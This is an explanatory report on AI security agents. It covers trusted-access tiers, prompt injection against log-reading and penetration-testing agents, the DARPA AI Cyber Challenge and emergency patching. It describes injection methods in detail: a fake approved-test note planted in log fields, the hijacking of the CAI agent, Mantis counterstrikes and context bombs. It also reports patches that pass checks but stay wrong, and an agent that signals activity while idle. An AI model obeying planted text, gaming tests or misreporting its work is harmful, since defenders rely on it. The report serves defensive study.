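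They did not test any agents, however, and they go too far in claiming that agents can't rephrase a refused request or try again. A developer can program an agent to do both, switch to another model, or call a person. The payment company should make sure its agent at least calls a person when a model refuses a request, and never records a refused task as complete.

### Why providers can't rely on a claim

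Campbell and colleagues call it a failure that models don't give proper weight to authorisation. The providers can fairly answer that anyone can type "I am authorised". Campbell and colleagues themselves note that attackers often pose as security researchers to get around a model's restrictions, much as ARTEX's users presented their attacks as penetration tests.

A model might even be right to become more suspicious when someone mentions authorisation. Suppose one in 100 people who ask it to decode a malicious script is an attacker. In the competition, about one request in 20 mentioned authorisation. If real defenders mention it as rarely but half of all attackers do, someone who mentions it has about a 9% chance of being an attacker, up from 1%. The 50% is a guess, but the chance rises as long as attackers mention authorisation more often than defenders do.

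The content of a request may not distinguish a defender from an attacker either. Hugging Face wanted a list of every credential in a log so that it could cancel them, but a thief who had stolen the log could ask for the same list, in the same words, in order to use them. A filter given only the text has the same problem as the SmartVault's evaluator, who saw only the video. Campbell and colleagues want models to analyse the user's intent. A longer conversation may sometimes reveal it, but a careful attacker can fake a convincing one.

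The missing information has to come from outside the conversation. A provider can check who the customer is, which systems it is responsible for, and whether its past use of the model fits the stated purpose. The provider can then loosen the filter for that customer alone, and withdraw the permission if it finds misuse.

### Trusted access since July 2026

Programmes of this kind existed before the attack. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* noted in July that OpenAI, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, already restricted their models with the strongest hacking abilities to approved users.

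The largest change for ordinary defenders came in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations defending their own systems, and some smaller firms and individual researchers | A few days |
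| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only | Possibly a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | A small number of verified organisations, reviewed with the US government | Not stated |

Defense Access covers the work Hugging Face needed in July. Anthropic says unverified users can still use its generally available models to triage alerts, review code and fix known flaws.

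Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, five times each. Without verification, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first message. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6% for the same model with no safeguards, so the safeguards on the Red Team tier had almost no effect on its performance.

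The results on preventing misuse are encouraging, although four successful attacks in 50 is not negligible for a tier that Anthropic expects many companies to join. Every task in the benchmark was an attack, so the results don't measure how often Defense Access still refuses legitimate defenders. The commands that triggered the filter in those 46 attempts might also appear in the log of a real intrusion. A second test, using records of past incidents submitted by real responders, would measure these refusals directly.

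The programme also requires Anthropic to retain customers' data to check for misuse. Hugging Face had seen an advantage in keeping the attack data on its own systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the retained data in cloud storage they control, and has made a temporary exception for organisations already approved to use certain models without retention. A company that can't let stolen credentials pass through an outside model will still need its own model.

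OpenAI has also expanded access to its cyber models, while restricting its newest model. SC Media's *OpenAI’s Astra restrictions are another warning shot for security teams* reports that only customers with Daybreak Blue access can use the most advanced security functions of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the defenders with access to its cyber models. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* repeated Brockman's call for rapid adoption and extended it to governments.

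Most of the successes that the two companies report involve finding flaws before an attack. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. In a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws reported by AI models, including OpenAI's, and confirmed 95% of them. This work is valuable, but a team can do it without time pressure and try again if a model refuses. These successes are weaker evidence of how the models would perform for a responder who has an intruder on the network and a log full of live attack code.

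Timing also limits the benefit. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The payment company would therefore have to apply before an incident, then submit logs from an old intrusion and count the refusals. It should also run the same logs through a model on its own machines, because the provider can suspend access and an intruder may force the company to disconnect from outside services.

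## Prompt injection: instructions planted in the data a security agent reads

The logs that Hugging Face's responders submitted in July 2026 were full of real attack commands, which accidentally set off the providers' filters. In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately writes text that the model will treat as instructions from its operator.

### Why security agents are exposed

An office assistant encounters hostile text only when someone gets a malicious email or web page in front of it, but a security agent reads such text routinely because its job is to examine what intruders leave behind. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models in security operations, points out that attackers deliberately write many of the fields in a security log. For example, a web server records the address a visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request. The visitor can put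 any words in either field, so an attacker can plant text there without first breaking in or tricking an employee into opening a file.

Ordinary software has had a similar problem for decades. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can't run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the operator's instruction and the intruder's log entry.

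Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the problem to attention, the calculation a model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. For each token, the model computes a weighted sum over the tokens it can see:

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *v*ᵢ is the information that token *i* can contribute. Its weight, *w*ᵢ, depends on how well its key, *k*ᵢ, matches the query, *q*, of the token the model is processing, and *d* is the length of each key. The formula has no term for who wrote token *i*. Developers label the parts of a prompt, and training can teach a model to give less weight to text labelled as data, but a well-chosen sentence may overcome this learned tendency. A parameterised database query, by contrast, keeps commands and data separate whatever the visitor types.

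### From a planted sentence to a closed alert

Suppose the intruder at the payment company guesses that a language model triages the company's alerts. Before signing in with the backup account's stolen password, the intruder changes the name their software reports to the server. The new name includes a fake note from the security team that describes tonight's activity as part of an approved test.

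The server records the name exactly as received. When the sign-in raises an alert, the triage software builds a prompt from the operator's instruction, the alert and the surrounding log entries, including the planted sentence. Notes about approved tests usually accompany harmless activity, so the planted sentence makes the model more likely to judge the sign-in harmless. If it does, the software closes the alert.

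The intruder has not changed the agent, its instructions or its permissions. The error can also spread if the agent writes a summary for the morning shift, because the summary may state as fact that there was an approved test and leave out the log entry that would have made a person suspicious.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tested planted log entries on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with 200 logs in each condition. The model had to classify logs, summarise them or recommend a remedy. Direct commands to override its instructions didn't work. The most effective attack on classification tried to give the model a different role. Summaries were much more vulnerable than classifications or recommendations, so a supervisor who reads only the summary could be misled. Results from one small model don't show how often current models fail, but the difference between tasks makes sense, because a summary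 has to describe what the log contains, including the attacker's words, while a classification has only a few possible values.

The note in the payment example is a lie rather than an instruction, so a model that never obeyed instructions in a log could still accept it, as a human analyst might. The agent therefore has to check such claims against records the intruder can't write to, such as the company's calendar of approved tests.

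### Hijacking an agent through the server it examines

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source agent that searches systems for weaknesses and can run commands. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which hosts the project. Rynning, who works at Oracle, found and reported the flaw. CAI does penetration testing rather than defence, but like many defensive agents, it reads hostile material and can take actions.

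The researchers set up a malicious web server and had the agent examine it. The server's first reply looked ordinary, but the full page contained a disguised command and a message about a security flaw, written to look like a system notice. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine, so the researchers intercepted it. All this took less than 20 seconds.

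The agent's stated priorities made the attack easier. Its instructions were to exploit weaknesses automatically where possible, so running a command that looked like evidence of a weakness seemed part of the job. CAI also wrapped the server's reply in a label with an instruction to treat the reply as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label made the text look more trustworthy, although their published results don't isolate the label's effect.

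They tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each.

| Type of attack | Versions | Successes without the new guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Encoded commands | 4 | 39 of 40 |
| Commands assembled from variables | 2 | 19 of 20 |
| Scripts the agent writes and runs later | 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Look-alike characters | 2 | 17 of 20 |
| Commands run through the Python language | 1 | 8 of 10 |
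| Instructions hidden in comments | 1 | 7 of 10 |

Overall, 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. The paper's claim of a 100% success rate means only that every version worked at least once.

The researchers then added guardrails, including filters that look for suspicious patterns in web pages and blocks on writing certain scripts. None of the 140 attempts succeeded against them. This is limited evidence that the guardrails would stop other attacks, because the researchers tested them on the attacks they had designed them to stop, and one filter looks for a phrase from those attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile. SC Media's contributed article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a study by Nasr and others in which human testers who could adapt their attacks got past all 12 of the defences they tried.

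The experiment also covers only one agent, CAI, and the paper doesn't break its results down by language model. So the experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that current security agents in general are unsafe without such defences, although the underlying weakness isn't specific to CAI.

### Injection as a defence, and the innocent scanner

AI attackers are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used this weakness to build a defence called Mantis. Mantis runs decoy services beside the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious flaw. When a visitor gets into a decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the decoy's reply. Control codes hide these instructions on a person's screen, but an AI agent reads the raw text.

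The instructions can lead the attacker's agent into a "tarpit", a fake file system with endless folders, which wastes its time and raises the attacker's bill for using the model. In a "counterstrike", they get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

Pasquini and colleagues ran three attacking agents, using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three training machines that were very easy to break into. The agents succeeded in about 90% of attempts without Mantis and fewer than 3% with it. Mantis trapped or hacked them in about 95% of attempts. The easy machines made this a harder test for Mantis, because an agent could quickly find the real flaw instead of the decoy. But these models are old. An attacker who knows about Mantis can also instruct an agent to avoid its decoys. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that attackers would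 then have to put people back in charge of their agents, which would make large campaigns more expensive.

All three "attackers" were penetration testing tools, so Mantis would have treated a tester the company had hired the same way as a thief. Pasquini and colleagues assume that anyone who exploits a decoy's weakness is probably malicious. That is reasonable for the login page, where a visitor has to attack the form. But the decoy file server responds to any anonymous login, which is a normal way to use some public file servers. A researcher surveying the internet, or the company's own inventory software, could trigger it.

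An innocent scanner caught in the tarpit loses time and money, and its report on the server is useless. The counterstrike is much worse, because the payment company might take over the computer of a tester who also holds other clients' data, or a machine that the attacker had hijacked from another victim. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems and ran their experiments on isolated systems. Requiring a person's approval would help only if that person could find out who owned the other machine.

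A newer, gentler technique is the context bomb, which is text in a decoy password that triggers the safety guardrails of the attacker's model, so that the model refuses to continue. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes a test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. Tracebit ran five models a total of 152 times in a simulated Amazon cloud account. According to The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*, the share of runs that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5% with context bombs. In October, Townsend's *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (2026) reported reductions of up to 91% in attack success and a 23-fold rise in the cost of a successful attack. Tracebit had not tested models with their guardrails removed, which a determined attacker could use.

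A benign scanner that reads a context bomb stops, which does far less harm than a counterstrike. But attackers can stop a defender's agent in the same way. The Indian Express reports that the security company Socket found planted prompts meant to shut down AI-assisted malware analysis by asking for instructions to build nuclear or biological weapons. A company that plants context bombs also has to keep its own agents from reading them during an investigation.

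### The claim about 90 organisations

It is harder to tell how often injection succeeds outside experiments. In a February press release, CrowdStrike (2026) said that attackers had exploited generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations by "injecting malicious prompts". The report it promotes describes something narrower than the hijacking of more than 90 AI systems that this wording suggests.

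According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, someone uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a tool for building software, to a public code library in August 2025. The packages contained a program that prompted AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code.

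The AI tools were general-purpose assistants that programmers use, not security agents. The prompts came from a malicious program already running on the machine, so the attacker didn't have to hide them in material the tools were reading. The figure counts customers whose systems ran the program, so it doesn't show how many of the AI tools followed the prompts.

In a smaller example from the same report that is more relevant to security agents, attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI system that sorted incoming mail. CrowdStrike adds that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale.

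Attackers are clearly interested in prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions in material that AI agents read. SC Media cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% increase in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. There is still little public evidence that such attacks have succeeded against working security agents, perhaps partly because a successful injection can leave nothing more noticeable than a closed alert.

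### Why the problem may be permanent

David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model.

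He sees some value in marking outside text as data and in training models to prioritize instructions. He is more doubtful about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways. He also warns against products that claim to stop injection completely, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Reducing the risk of each attempt helps less when attempts are cheap. Suppose a defence stops 99% of injections and each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

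1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. If every command planted a new sentence, an attacker working at ARTEX's higher rate of 1,500 commands an hour would make 300 attempts in 12 minutes.

Real attempts are not independent, because similarly worded injections tend to fail together. Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, and advises companies to record and investigate failed tool calls, which may be early signs of an attack. If someone at the payment company reviews those records, they might find the intruder before the 300th attempt.

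### What training against injection can cost

Training a model to ignore planted instructions can make it worse at its job. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained to resist injection. One training method, StruQ, uses markers to separate instructions from data. Another, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions. Meta SecAlign is Meta's later version of that method.

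The models attempted 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in office work, banking, travel and workplace messaging. The researchers added attack-like phrases to some of the information the agents retrieved, but the agents took their first step before reading any of that information.

| Model | Training against injection | Failed at the first step | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
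| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

The StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software couldn't read, while the SecAlign models refused to act. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, one SecAlign model replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool to do so. The agent software treated such failures as temporary and tried again, often getting the same result until it ran out of steps.

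Li and Zhao's main finding, a failure rate of 47–77% at the first step against about 3% for ordinary models, excludes Meta SecAlign, which failed at the first step on only 5.2% of tasks and completed almost as many tasks as the ordinary Llama 3 model. Models could also complete a task after failing at the first step. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but completed 80%, so it must have recovered from at least about three-quarters of those failures.

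The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and none of the tasks involved security work. Li and Zhao expect larger models to have the same problem to a different degree, but didn't test any.

Another of their results matters more for security agents, because security logs are full of phrases such as "bypass certificate validation". Li and Zhao gave the models 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing such phrases. The ordinary Llama 3 model refused none of them, while the SecAlign version refused 24.6% and the StruQ version 70.5%. Li and Zhao also found that both trained versions refused far fewer attacks than the ordinary model. However, they seem to have built the test set partly around attacks that ordinary models refuse and trained ones carry out, which would bias the comparison against the training.

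A model trained against injection may not work as well as the original, so the payment company should run both on its past alerts, with and without planted text. It should count the tasks each model fails to finish as well as the injections each model resists.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to ask what that attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Ordinary code, which planted text can't override, should limit what those tools can do. The CAI researchers recommend running their agent in a disposable container, a closed-off environment that resets after each session. If the container holds no company passwords, an attacker who hijacks the agent gains little unless they also find a flaw in the container software.

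David C also favours a rule that came out of an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. This works well for an assistant that reads email from strangers. But a security agent that had just read an intruder's log entry would have only the intruder's privileges, so it couldn't isolate the server the intruder was using.

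The Agents Rule of Two, which SC Media describes, is a little less strict. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. An agent does all three if it reads logs, has access to the payment server and can isolate that server.

The company could instead divide the work. One model would read the logs without any tools and choose a recommendation from a short fixed list, such as "isolate this server" or "ask an analyst". A separate program would check the choice against the company's rules before acting. It might allow one payment server to go offline without approval, but never allow the agent to wipe a disk. The planted text would never reach the part that issues commands. Google DeepMind's CaMeL design works similarly. The model proposes actions, which are carried out only if a fixed set of rules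 allows them. According to SC Media, no mainstream agent framework has adopted CaMeL.

Even in this design, planted text can make the model choose the wrong item on the list. In triage, dismissing the alert helps an intruder most. The company could let the model raise an alert's priority freely, but let it close an alert only when a record the intruder can't alter confirms the harmless explanation. Attackers could still provoke false alarms, and analysts would have more alerts to read, so the agent would save the company less time.

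## Automatic repair: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and patches that pass tests but fail

A short list of permitted actions can restrain an agent that triages alerts or isolates servers. It is less useful for repair, because the agent writes new code and nobody can list every acceptable change in advance. The usual safeguard is to test the new code before it goes live. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that repair software on their own, shows how much those tests can miss.

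### Finding and repairing flaws unaided

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Forty-two teams entered, seven reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis of the contest in *SoK*. Their group includes organisers and competitors, some from the winning team, Team Atlanta.

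The finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours on projects drawn from real open-source software, written in C and Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one of Team Atlanta's repair tools, teams could not intervene once they had deployed their systems.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in the scored projects. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that a language model could not simply reproduce a memorised answer. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. A system could earn points in four ways.

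| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, such as one that crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that repairs the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on another tool's security alert | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organisers also reduced a system's total on each project according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. A system lost 6% if half its submissions were right, and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a reduction of (1 − *a*)⁴, where *a* is the system's accuracy.

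This penalty is mild. Suppose a system has 8 points from two correct submissions and is considering a patch that has a one-in-three chance of being right. A correct patch would add up to 6 points, while a wrong one would lower accuracy to two-thirds and lose the system about 0.1 points, so it should submit the patch. Theori got fewer than a third of its patches right but lost only about 7% of its points. That loss was still enough to drop it from second place ($3 million) to third ($1.5 million).

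Contest organizers have good reason to encourage attempts, but one bad patch could cost the payment company a day's sales. An agent tuned to win under the contest's rules would change the company's code too readily.

### What the final figures mean

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA describes the 43 patched flaws as 68% of those identified, but they are 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 found. At the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

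The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 such flaws and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C.

The presentation defines the widely quoted cost of about $152 per task as the cost of one success of any kind, including a correct verdict on an alert, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 figure is too high as an estimate for a single user, because seven teams were often repairing the same flaw, but it also leaves out two years of engineers' work.

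Much of the difference between teams came from reliability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), scored 219.4. Two strong systems nearly stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large project filled their disks. Even Team Atlanta's system did no useful work on one set of Java tasks, but it kept signaling that it was running. An operator who checked only that signal would have believed the agent was looking for flaws.

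### How a wrong patch passes

Automatic repair systems usually accept a patch if the new code builds into a working program, the known attack fails, and the project's existing tests pass. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check ordinary functions.

Suppose the payment company's website uses this Python function to show customers their receipts:

```python
def read_receipt(name):
    return open("/receipts/" + name).read()
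```

A customer who asks for `1042.txt` gets a receipt. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so an attacker who asks for `../secrets/keys.txt` leaves the receipts folder and reads the company's secret keys. An agent might try either of these repairs, adding one of them as the function's first lines:

```python
# Patch A
if name.startswith("../"):
    raise ValueError("not allowed")

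# Patch B
if "/" in name:
    raise ValueError("not allowed")
```

The company's only test asks for `1042.txt`. Both patches pass it, both stop the known attack, and the program runs normally with either.

| Request | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| `1042.txt`, the existing test | Shows the receipt | Shows the receipt |
| `../secrets/keys.txt`, the known attack | Refuses | Refuses |
| `./../secrets/keys.txt`, a variation on the attack | Reveals the keys | Refuses |
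| `2025/1042.txt`, an older receipt in a subfolder | Shows the receipt | Refuses |

Patch A leaves the flaw in place, because a single dot means "this folder" and an attacker can put one in front of the original path. Patch B closes the flaw but stops customers from seeing older receipts. A better repair works out where the path finally leads and then checks that the destination is inside the receipts folder:

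```python
from pathlib import Path

def read_receipt(name):
    folder = Path("/receipts").resolve()
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    return path.read_text()
```

Even this version could be wrong for a particular company. If staff had moved old receipts to another disk and left a link in the folder, the check would refuse those receipts. An agent couldn't learn about the link from the function or its test, so it would have to look at the live system or ask someone.

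The three checks are a proxy for a correct repair, like the proxies that reward-trained defenders exploit in simulators. An agent that revises its patch until the checks pass may stop at Patch A or B, because it gets no signal that either is wrong. Testing against more attacks would expose Patch A, and more tests of ordinary use would expose Patch B.

### What experts found in patches that had passed

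The organisers of the challenge knew about this problem and reviewed submitted patches by hand after the final. Zhang and colleagues then measured it separately with two coding agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent) and MultiRetrieval (a simple repair agent from Team Atlanta). Both agents received the attack and the crash report for each of the 63 flaws and had several attempts at a patch. Two experts examined the patches that passed every automatic check.

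| System | Passed the automatic checks | Wrong on expert review |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |

The counts appear to refer to flaws rather than individual patches, because the remaining 31 and 33 match the number of flaws each agent repaired. The share of individual attempts that were wrong may therefore have been higher.

Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for instance, an agent might only cap the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked only one of the routes to the flaw. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but miscoloured pixels at the edges of pictures. Another made part of a program's encoding code unreachable, and a third introduced a memory leak. In the network tool Wireshark, some patches used the length stated in a packet without checking it, because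 the agent didn't know which lengths the program had already verified.

Deleting code was sometimes the right repair. The organisers had planted a few back doors that served no legitimate purpose, and removing them fully fixed the problem. A rule that forbids an agent from deleting any code would therefore block some good patches.

The full systems in the final did better. Team Atlanta's patches were 84% accurate and Trail of Bits' were 79%, and Zhang and colleagues treat the remaining 16 to 21% as semantically incorrect. The more accurate teams tended to test each patch against several attacks, have a language model criticise it, or use fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause faults. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, had no incorrect patches. But it earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patches,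 and Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict filtering and an easier mix of flaws partly explain its perfect record.

Fuzzing would probably catch Patch A if the fuzzer could recognise that a file came from outside the folder, but it would not catch Patch B, which never crashes or reveals anything. The company could find Patch B's error by replaying a month of ordinary requests through the old and new versions and looking at every difference.

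Automatic repair can also fix flaws beyond those the known attack exploits. One program contained the same mistake in five places in a single long function. Some systems had triggered only a few of the five, but they recognised the pattern and repaired them all.

The two coding agents used a Claude model from February 2025, and Zhang and colleagues report striking progress in repair since then, so the error rate of 38 to 46% probably overstates how often a current model goes wrong. The language model cost between $2 and $4 per flaw, while expert review took one person about a week for each agent, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw. As patches get cheaper, review becomes a larger share of the total cost, and a company under pressure may be tempted to skip it.

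### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

People also make rushed protective changes that pass the wrong checks. Cloudflare filters and delivers web traffic for other companies. On 5 December 2025, requests for sites that accounted for about 28% of its web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The company's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it looks for attacks, and the engineers were raising the limit on that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. While releasing the change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off.

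They did this through a different system, which sends a change to every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used this off switch on that type of rule before. Using it triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and Cloudflare's older servers started returning error messages. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Engineers had reversed the change by 09:12 UTC.

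Cloudflare's account describes people making both changes and mentions no AI agent. The firewall change looked risky and was released gradually, but the change that looked harmless was not. An agent that judged which of its own actions were risky could easily make the same mistake. Operators can avoid relying on that judgement by releasing every change gradually. Cloudflare had begun working towards this after a similar outage on 18 November but had not finished.

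### The PHP flaws and the outages of November 2026

Waiting can also be dangerous, as two flaws in PHP showed the following autumn. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In some setups, an attacker could use the flaws to take over a server. Researchers at the security company Calif found them in August 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and worked privately on a repair with PHP's maintainers and others.

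*AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) reports that the patch was due on 22 October, but PHP's developers released it a day early after details leaked. Amazon's decoy systems had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night.

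National security agencies advised organisations to patch immediately or consider going offline, according to ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’*. Many chose to disconnect. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* lists the Port of Rotterdam and numerous Dutch hospitals among those that took their sites offline as a precaution.

Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. They may be right, since the flaws were difficult to exploit on a live server. But the low number doesn't prove that waiting would have been safe, because so many organisations had patched, filtered their traffic or disconnected. Many struggled to confirm that they were protected, because version numbers were unreliable and outside scans missed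 some vulnerable servers and flagged some safe ones. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* adds that PHP's maintainers soon announced a related flaw that affected even fully patched versions.

In mid-November a series of outages hit American companies and public services, and some commentators blamed hurried patching. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security, who says emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. At 45 minutes of expert review each, that would take about 900 hours, which is feasible for Microsoft but not for a small open-source project.

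The evidence about individual outages is much weaker.

| Outage | Reported cause | Was it a security patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | A contractor's technician forced through the installation of a router on a faulty line | No |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release that morning | Not established |

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the agency's head gave the first explanation to Congress. A person made that change, and it was unrelated to flaws found by AI. JPMorgan confirmed the bug in a statement to Cybernews, reported in *Microsoft, banks, flights, and even 911*. The link to a software release comes from Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, which cites the official's remarks to Fox Business. Neither account describes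 the release as a security patch or mentions an AI agent.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patches were sometimes causing short-term disruption. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress there was no indication that the outages were related. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, states that patches for flaws found by AI caused outages at banks and the National Security Agency, but it cites no source. Hurried patching may well have contributed to some of that week's disruption, but no public evidence shows that an AI security agent caused any of it.

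### Weighing delay against a bad patch

An operator has to decide how long to test a patch while the flaw stays open. Let *p* be the probability that someone breaks in during the testing period, and *L* the loss if they do. Let *s* be the probability that the patch really closes the flaw. Releasing the patch untested raises the chance of an outage by *q*, and an outage costs *D*. Releasing it at once is better when

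*p* × *s* × *L* > *q* × *D*

This is the threshold for automatic action from the malware example, with the cost of waiting added. Suppose testing takes the payment company 12 hours and lowers the chance of an outage from 10% to 2%, so *q* is 8%. If an outage costs $300,000, testing saves $24,000 on average. If a break-in costs $2 million and *s* is 80%, about the accuracy of the two leading finalists, the company should skip the test only when *p* is above 1.5%.

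For most flaws, *p* is probably far lower. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck told Khaleej Times that of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. That figure covers exploitation anywhere in the world at any time in the year, while *p* covers one company over 12 hours. An agent that treated every new flaw as an emergency would cause many outages to prevent a few break-ins. For an exposed PHP server on the evening of 21 October, though, 1.5% might have been a low estimate.

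The company can often lower *p* without changing its program. During the PHP emergency, Cloudflare added firewall rules about nine hours before the announcement, according to The Vanguard USA. Most of the confirmed break-ins that ITPro describes involved firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, and closing that access would have blocked that route. An agent can make such changes quickly and reverse them if they cause trouble. The changes also give the company time to test the permanent repair.

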